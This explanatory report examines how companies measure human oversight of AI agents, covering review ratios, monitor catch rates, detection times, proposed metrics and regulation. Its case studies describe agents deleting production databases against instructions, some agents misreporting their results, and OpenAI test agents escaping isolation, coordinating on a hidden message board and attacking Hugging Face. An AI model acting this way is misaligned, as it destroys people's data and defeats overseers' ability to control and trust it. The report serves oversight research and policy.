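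The rates in the table use different units, so a 5% handoff rate can't be compared directly with interruptions in 9% of coding turns. If a service agent makes eight tool calls per conversation, handing over 5% of conversations amounts to about 0.6 handoffs per 100 calls. A company could make this conversion from its own logs, but the result would still leave out the oversight staff provide by reading transcripts and writing rules. A browser agent that asks for one confirmation in a 50-step booking averages two per 100 steps, but that one confirmation may be all the booking needs if it comes before the payment.

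## Who tracks oversight, and what they publish

AI companies run large numbers of their own agents, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how their staff use them. Each company chose its own measures, so the figures can't be compared directly.

### Research at OpenAI

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, based on eight-hour days. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. At the August rate, a researcher with an average share of this activity has about 25 hours of agent work to oversee each day. They could give each agent-hour 19 minutes if they spent the whole day watching, and less than five if they spent a quarter of it.

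Many researchers' computing use is far from the average. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000.

OpenAI reports that people intervened in over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but this share may overstate how often researchers step in. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which people are probably less likely to have checked. The share also excludes failed tasks and counts a task with one correction the same as a task with ten.

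OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. As evidence, it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents write. But that fraction is a poor guide to the agents' influence on decisions, because an agent can recommend an expensive training run in one paragraph.

In August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra, its most capable model, in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A measure of oversight that covered only Astra would have missed the work that moved to other models.

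### Research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. To measure how much of the research Claude performs, Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

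Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none was fully autonomous. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3. The share Claude led therefore depends heavily on where a rater draws the line between directing an agent closely and supervising it. The definition of "leads" also assumes that a person supervises, but does not measure how closely.

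According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

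In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an online monitor checks each of their actions before it runs, and an offline monitor examines it afterwards. The table gives weekly figures, converted from the published ones where necessary.

| Stage | Published figure | Approximate number a week |
|---|---|---|
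| Agents' decisions | More than 1 billion in August | 225 million |
| Decisions the online monitor blocks | About one in 47,000 | 4,800 |
| Transcripts the offline monitor flags | One to two per 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged cases that go to people | About 50 a week | 50 |

If the 100,000 flagged transcripts are one to two of every 1,000 examined, the offline monitor examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people receive about one in every one to two million. This excludes whatever staff read while working with their own agents. The two monitors may not cover the same activity, because the weekly decisions work out to only two to five per transcript.

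The monitors check every action but send very few cases to a human reviewer. The block rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitors catch.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most complex tasks. The company offers this as evidence that Claude's code works. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But the model judging the sessions counted one as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. If staff checked less carefully and missed more mistakes, they would make fewer corrections and the measured success rate could rise.

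### What outsiders can see

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like these.

Outside evaluators may have to leave out much of their evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions. Readers of a similar report on oversight might learn the evaluator's conclusions without being able to check them.

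Outsiders can at least compare the documentation for agents that companies sell. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records the safety features and other properties of 30 agents, using public information and emails with developers. It describes the field as inconsistently documented. An index like this can show that an agent has an approval setting, but not how often people use it.

### Five proposed metrics

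*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation inside AI companies. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The table below lists the five metrics that concern oversight most directly, and its last column gives examples from OpenAI and Anthropic that come close to each one.

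| Metric | What a company would need | Main weakness | Closest published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A list of such decisions, and a staff survey each time they make one | Staff may understate the AI's part | OpenAI's statement that people make the main decisions |
| Researchers' time | Software that sorts on-screen activity, such as writing code or reviewing AI output | It misses mental effort and raises privacy concerns | None in the two September posts |
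| Retrospectives on defects | Labels for AI-generated work and its review, and a record of defects found later | Some defects stay hidden | Anthropic's study of past bugs |
| Subversion incidents | A definition, and monitoring that can detect attempts | AI systems may evade detection | OpenAI's incident reports |
| Permission lists | A list of what AI systems may do and the human review each action requires | Practice may differ from policy | Default permissions in product documentation |

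The survey of high-stakes decisions would cover, for example, launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams and deploying a model. Staff would record what oversight they exercised and whether the AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the existing sign-off process.

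The time-tracking metric would provide a direct record of hours spent checking AI output, which earlier studies of review lack. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the median and mean share of time that researchers spend on each activity. Third parties could write the time-tracking software.

Retrospectives take more work, but they could show whether reduced review is causing harm. Suppose a company samples 1,000 AI-written changes each quarter and finds defects in 2% of the changes a person reviewed and 5% of the unreviewed ones. People review 800 of the sampled changes in the first quarter and 400 in the second, so the overall defect rate rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, although the agents haven't become any worse. The company can see this only if it reports the two groups separately. Even then, teams may skip review of the safest changes, which would make the benefit of review look smaller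 than it is.

The closest published example is Anthropic's finding that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. This retrospective test evaluated the machine reviewer and didn't compare code that people had reviewed with code they hadn't.

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how they detected each incident, how severe it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. In September OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and released six, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. The number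 of reports will depend on how hard the company looks for such behaviour, so an increase could mean better monitoring.

Permission lists are among the easiest records to produce, because companies have to decide what their agents may do anyway. A list could specify, for instance, whether an agent may change live code without human review. It would show which reviews the company requires, though exceptions may be common and reviewers may approve without reading.

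Chan and colleagues expect the companies to collect most of this data. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, because the details could reveal strategy or security weaknesses. They also warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Independent groups could check the results or run the surveys themselves. Chan and colleagues also propose that a company test its monitoring by instructing an AI system to sabotage the company's research in a controlled setting, then measuring how often its oversight catches the attempts. Anthropic's figures on its monitors don't include this catch rate.

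### Testing whether staff understand the work

None of these metrics measures whether the people in charge understand what their agents have made. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June report said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

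In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defence. Those people can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process, and show that they properly considered the results. They don't have to explain model behaviour that the field doesn't understand. The auditors give little notice to prevent cramming, because they are assessing what people understood when they approved the work.

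The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the gap. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have proposed no thresholds at which their published metrics would trigger limits.

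The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance is about 58%, and raising it to 99% takes 90 audits. Even if all 17 pass, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as code with little evidence of human review.

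They support their proposal with data from leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and the rate was far lower for accounts they classed as automated fleets. This agrees with what He and colleagues found about review at the company they studied. But comments per line is a rough measure of attention, since it would also fall if agents wrote longer code to do the same job, or if reviewers read carefully but commented less. It also doesn't directly measure understanding, which the audits would test.

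The audits would require auditors with expertise comparable to that of the staff they question, and long-term access to code and internal documents. Auditors would also have to judge how much understanding is enough, and teams could learn to rehearse their answers. Still, a passed audit would be better evidence of oversight than an approval click, because someone would have had to explain the work.

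### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it.

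Article 14 sets one numerical minimum. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The rule sets no minimum for how long they spend on the review or how many false matches they catch.

The agentic AI framework from Singapore's IMDA leaves each organisation to choose which actions need human approval. It calls for audits to address the problem of reviewers approving actions without reading them, but sets no target for the share of problems they should catch.

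California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers AI companies' internal use of their own models. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. A developer could comply without publishing any count of reviews or interventions.

Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist and don't test staff understanding. US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing models in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, calling them novel and rapidly evolving. Some industries license individuals based on their knowledge, including nuclear plant operators, but engineers understand nuclear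 plants much better than AI models.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It opposes rules that require such approval. In its recommendations, as quoted in online notes by jc-aiwiki, the company warns that these rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policy to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

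The practical part of this argument is strong. At five seconds each, approving the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would take about 1.4 million hours, a month's work for nearly 8,700 people. Testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a smaller share as prompts accumulated, so a rule requiring far more prompts would probably make each review worse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since approval requirements would make its agents less attractive to customers, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

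One argument for requiring some minimum is that Anthropic's alternative is harder to verify. A regulator can check whether somebody approved an action much more easily than whether that person was in a position to intervene. Someone who has stopped following the work may have a stop button but not know when to press it. Chan and colleagues add that companies may fail to exercise the oversight they are capable of, because of cost or negligence. They leave open whether governments should require minimum levels of human involvement in AI research. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, took a firmer position in 2024. According to Bodkin and colleagues, its consensus statement said that AI systems should not replicate or upgrade themselves without a person's express consent and help.

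An oversight minimum could apply only to irreversible actions, though that might still be a lot of work. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to its internal agents, they would need about eight million approvals a month, which at 30 seconds each would occupy about 420 people full time. The true share could be much higher or lower. A rule covering only training run launches or model releases would require far fewer approvals, and reviewers could spend hours on each.

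Lawmakers could also set a minimum standard for results, such as the share of planted dangerous actions that a company's oversight must catch. Machine reviewers might meet that standard more easily than people, judging by Anthropic's experiment, in which the machine blocked 89% of the commands. An argument for requiring human involvement therefore has to rest on the kinds of mistake that machines miss, or on the value of having people who understand the work and are accountable for it, rather than on catch rates for obviously dangerous commands.

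## When a falling oversight ratio means rising risk

A company's ratio of human reviews to agent actions can fall for good reasons or bad ones. The fall lets more mistakes through only if agents still make mistakes as often as before, the lost reviews were stopping some of them, and nothing else now stops them instead.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues call the oversight that an activity needs its "oversight demand". The oversight gap is that demand minus the oversight people achieve. They were writing about AI research, but the definitions fit any work that agents do. Demand rises when agents produce more work per hour or affect decisions with higher stakes, and it falls when agents become less error-prone. The oversight a company achieves depends partly on its capacity, meaning its expertise, staff and monitoring tools, and partly on how much of that capacity it uses.

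The oversight ratio can therefore fall while the gap shrinks. Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine work could free people to do more checking, that agents' logs are easier to audit than most human work, and that a company can monitor agents continuously, which staff would not accept for themselves. They add that people might instead spend the freed time on advancing AI, which could raise the demand for oversight again.

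Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in demand, because people disagree about how much safety is worth its cost. To put a number on the gap, someone has to choose a tolerance. If agents take N actions, a fraction p of them dangerous, and the company accepts T dangerous actions getting through, then its reviewers need to stop this share of the dangerous ones:

Share to stop = 1 − T ÷ (N × p)

Suppose a company accepts one dangerous action getting past its reviewers each month. If its agents take 10,000 actions a month and 0.1% are dangerous, reviewers need to stop nine of the ten dangerous actions, or 90%. If the agents take a million actions a month and the same share are dangerous, reviewers need to stop 999 of 1,000, or 99.9%.

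### Three cases

As before, the expected number of dangerous actions that get through is N × p × (1 − q × c), where q is the share of actions reviewed and c is the catch rate. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's planted-command experiment, 13.6% for people and 89% for the machine reviewer. It assumes that 0.1% of actions are dangerous and that the reviewer sees every action.

| | People approve 10,000 actions | A machine reviews 10,000 actions | A machine reviews 1,000,000 actions |
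|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews per action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous actions attempted | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 8.6 | 1.1 | 110 |
| Share that reviewers need to stop | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Share they do stop | 13.6% | 89% | 89% |
| Gap in percentage points | 76.4 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Dangerous actions beyond the one accepted | 7.6 | 0.1 | 109 |

When the machine replaces people, expected accidents fall by 87% even though human reviews per action fall from one to zero. When the volume then grows, accidents rise a hundredfold, but the ratio can't reflect this because it is already zero.

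The gap in percentage points is also misleading. It is smaller for the machine at high volume (10.9) than for people at low volume (76.4), although the machine lets through 13 times as many dangerous actions. One percentage point represents 0.1 dangerous actions when the agent takes 10,000 actions, and 10 when it takes a million. The gap is easier to interpret as a number of accidents.

The change in the number of accidents equals the growth in volume, times the change in how often agents attempt something dangerous, times the change in the share of those attempts that reviewers miss. Going from people reviewing 10,000 actions to the machine reviewing a million multiplies accidents by 100 × 1 × (11% ÷ 86.4%), or about 12.7. The machine misses about an eighth of the share that people miss, so its advantage disappears once volume grows almost eightfold. To bring accidents back to 8.6 at a million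 actions, the machine would have to catch 99.1% of dangerous actions, or the agents would have to attempt them about a thirteenth as often.

The extra accidents come from the volume of actions, not the machine, since people approving a million actions would let 864 dangerous ones through. Whether 110 accidents is too many depends on what the extra work is worth and who is harmed. A company might accept them in return for a hundred times as much work, but a customer whose records it lost might not.

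A falling oversight ratio is more worrying when reviewers were catching more of the problems. If the company in the first column stopped reviewing without adding another safeguard, accidents would rise only from 8.6 to 10. If its reviewers had been catching 60% of problems, as in Yan's simulation, accidents would rise from 4 to 10.

The machine's advantage depends entirely on the 89% catch rate, which comes from plainly dangerous commands. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode caught 19%. At that rate, 8.1 of the ten dangerous actions would get through, barely fewer than with the human testers.

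### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every dangerous action the same weight. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 of the company's running software units and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Overwriting a scratch file would add as much to the total as one of these actions. Weighting actions by consequence partly fixes this, but accidents of the same kind also differ in how well people can recover from them. In the public reports of damaged or leaked files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31% of cases with a known outcome were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent.

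The formula also gives only an average, which doesn't show whether misses are spread out or happen together. Suppose ten agents each attempt the same dangerous command, and the reviewer misses 11% of such commands. If its mistakes are independent, at least one command gets through 69% of the time, but all ten almost never do. If it judges identical commands identically, all ten get through 11% of the time and none get through the other 89%. An average of 1.1 commands get through in both cases, but if each command deletes a database, losing ten in one day is much worse than losing one a month. Clustered misses are more likely with a machine reviewer, because a company's agents usually share the same one.

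An agent that keeps looking for another way to do something harmful also gets several chances to succeed. If the reviewer has an independent 89% chance of catching each attempt, an agent that tries three routes has a 30% chance of getting at least one past it, and an agent that tries five has a 44% chance. This applies only when the agent's aim is harmful. Often a blocked agent finds a safe alternative.

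The fraction p may not be fixed either. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so tests can understate how often they misbehave in ordinary work. If agents behave worse where nobody is checking, cutting review raises p as well as lowering q. Suppose the machine reviewer checks half of 10,000 actions. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous in both halves, 5.6 dangerous actions get through. If the rate is 0.3% in the unchecked half and still 0.1% in the checked half, 15.6 get through. It isn't clear whether this effect exists for deployed agents, or how large it is.

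Finally, people may get worse at stepping in. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do the work by hand could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems needed to spot errors. A company that went back to approving every action would restore its oversight ratio immediately, but it might not catch errors at its old rate. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether this happens, because it followed testers through a session rather than over months.

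### Time to detection

Time to detection is the time between a harmful action and the moment a person notices it. The formula covers only what happens up to the point when the action runs, but some harms grow until somebody notices them.

Suppose people approve 10,000 actions while working alongside an agent and notice any mistake that slips through within ten minutes (an invented figure, like the eight hours below). The 8.6 dangerous actions that slip through then go unnoticed for a total of about 1.4 hours. If a machine takes over the approvals and people check the results eight hours later, only 1.1 dangerous actions slip through, but they go unnoticed for a total of 8.8 hours. That is about an eighth as many dangerous actions, with six times as much total time for damage to spread. The extra time matters a great deal for a data leak or a wrong price on a website. For a deletion that finishes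 in seconds, it matters mainly if late discovery makes recovery harder.

In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where detection was known, noticed later in 10%, and remained unaware in about 8%. Security researchers reported these last cases, which typically involved silent leaks of passwords or keys. These figures probably make detection look better than it is, since people report only the harm they know about. Users often couldn't rely on the agent to report the harm. In 68% of cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

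The defect retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose would also report how long each defect took to find, by severity. Few published figures on coding agents include anything like this.

### Accidents with deployed agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to act without his permission.

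He doesn't seem to have been watching when the agent deleted the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he suspected it had happened "between my last session and now". Tom's Hardware places the discovery on the ninth day of his trial and describes him as still positive at the end of the eighth, so he probably noticed within about a day. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

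The agent had permission to change the live service's production database, and the freeze existed only as an instruction. Lemkin concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving the tools for restoring data and promising a planning-only mode. None of these fixes adds human review of individual actions.

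An oversight ratio would probably not have warned Lemkin. He was using the agent heavily, running up about $608 in extra charges in three and a half days and then over $200 in one day, but there is no sign that he checked it less on the ninth day than on the second. The warning sign was that, from the start, the agent could delete production data without anyone's approval.

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, had a faster accident in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent used an access token it had found, and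 the company hadn't realised the token allowed deletions. The Verge cautions that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation, and says the data was eventually recovered.

It is unclear how soon anybody noticed the deletion, but even a person watching the screen could hardly have understood the call and stopped it within nine seconds. Because the deletion was a single action, it could have happened under almost any oversight ratio, even if a person had reviewed 99% of the agent's actions that month. Weighting the ratio by consequence would have helped only if somebody had known what the token could do.

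Other cases also involve wide permissions. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント"6つの暴走"と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes an engineer at Amazon Web Services who used the company's Kiro agent to fix a minor bug in a cost-tracking tool. The agent had an operator's permissions and deleted the production environment to rebuild it, which took the tool offline for 13 hours in one Chinese region.

The most ordinary example also had the best outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a note from the agent admitting that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of class notes. Nobody had watched the agent, but because of the note, Baude learned of the deletion when he got back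 from lunch, and he recovered the files from Dropbox.

People disagree about whether more human approval would prevent such accidents. The security vendor Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report. Cyera found 344 that concerned companies, 137 of them with real damage. The agents almost always had access to a command line or code store and did not ask for confirmation of dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. The headline of the @IT article says more human approvals wouldn't prevent these accidents, and the article cites Anthropic's experiment.

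Cyera's estimate seems too high if people approve such requests as readily as the testers did. But prompts that appear only before irreversible actions would be rare, so people might read them. Removing an agent's permission to delete production data would be safer than either kind of prompt, since it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened during testing, not with a deployed product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and adds two from press reports. The 27 June date comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the 17 July date comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent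 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another in a shared system | Nothing |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Continued using the message board | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
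| 4–8 July | Overloaded the shared system, then set up a new message board | Staff rebuilt the system and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware |
| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems | An alert started an investigation that identified the agents |

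OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitors, software that checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on many training runs and on a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not run them on these evaluations, and it also left off the machine reviewer and other safeguards that it applies to its products. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the company had capacity for oversight but did not achieve it. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or to contact one another, but a service they needed for installing software was connected to the internet.

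The time to detection depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause nine days after the break-in started. Its investigation began almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. But some staff had noticed the early signs within about two weeks of the first message, and others received an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A company therefore needs to measure how long it takes to stop a problem after someone notices it, as well as how long it takes to notice.

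A human oversight ratio would have given no warning here either. Nobody approves each step of an automated test, so the ratio was presumably close to zero even in the weeks when nothing went wrong. The share of agent runs with a working monitor would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the cybersecurity tests had none. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate in hindsight, after improving its monitoring to find this kind of behaviour, and nobody had stopped the test after a real alert on 27 June.

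The incident also shows why a single value of p can mislead. Of the agents' 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. An average over all the tasks would have understated the danger from the hardest ones. The agents' mistakes also weren't independent. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated for OpenAI, found about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which around 700 joined the attack.

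These agents were not typical of deployed ones. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. It would therefore be wrong to apply the accident rate from the July tests to ordinary products, though models may also have behaved better because they recognised the new test.

OpenAI has since said that staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is still a long time at the speed these agents work. If the 70,000 messages that METR and Redwood Research counted were spread evenly over the six days from 8 to 13 July, the agents sent about 240 every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

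### Measures that make the ratio useful

The ratio becomes a usable warning sign when a company reports it with the number of actions, the catch rate, the time to detection and the incidents per action. The table gives an example from an invented company.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews per action | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Actions | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Planted dangerous actions that people or machines stopped | 15% | 80% |
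| Confirmed incidents | 9 | 8 |
| Incidents per 100,000 actions | 9 | 2 |
| Median time until a person noticed | 20 minutes | 3 hours |

The number of incidents stayed about the same while volume quadrupled and human reviews fell tenfold, because the catch rate rose. The problem is that people now take nine times as long to notice an incident, so the company should probably focus on monitoring and alerts. Asking people to approve more actions would do little good.

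Volume is the easiest of these measures to collect, although it depends on what counts as an action. Measuring catch rates requires planting dangerous actions, both obvious ones and ones that are hard to spot. A company should also plant them where it thinks reviewers are unnecessary, because a catch rate measured only where a monitor was running would have looked fine at OpenAI in July.

Incidents per action is the measure closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to use. A company expecting 1.1 incidents a month will see none in about a third of months, so a month without incidents is weak evidence of low risk. Public incident counts, such as Cyera's and that of Zhong and colleagues, lack the matching number of actions needed to calculate a rate. It can also be hard to establish whether an agent was responsible. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased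 by an AI agent* describes the loss of a finished edit of a Swedish reality show in 2026. Sources told a newspaper that an AI agent had deleted it, while the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup without ruling out the agent.

The accidents suggest adding a fifth measure, a list of the irreversible actions each agent can take without a check by a person or a machine. The list would have to include actions the agent could take using passwords and tokens that people have left where it can find them. Unlike the other measures, it could have revealed the danger at Replit and PocketOS before anything went wrong. It would also show where human attention is still useful.

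A falling ratio is a reason to investigate if action volume is growing faster than the share of missed dangers is shrinking, if people are taking longer to notice problems, if the list of unchecked irreversible actions is getting longer, or if nobody has measured the catch rate. But the ratio also falls when a company removes its agents' access to production data, because fewer actions then need approval.
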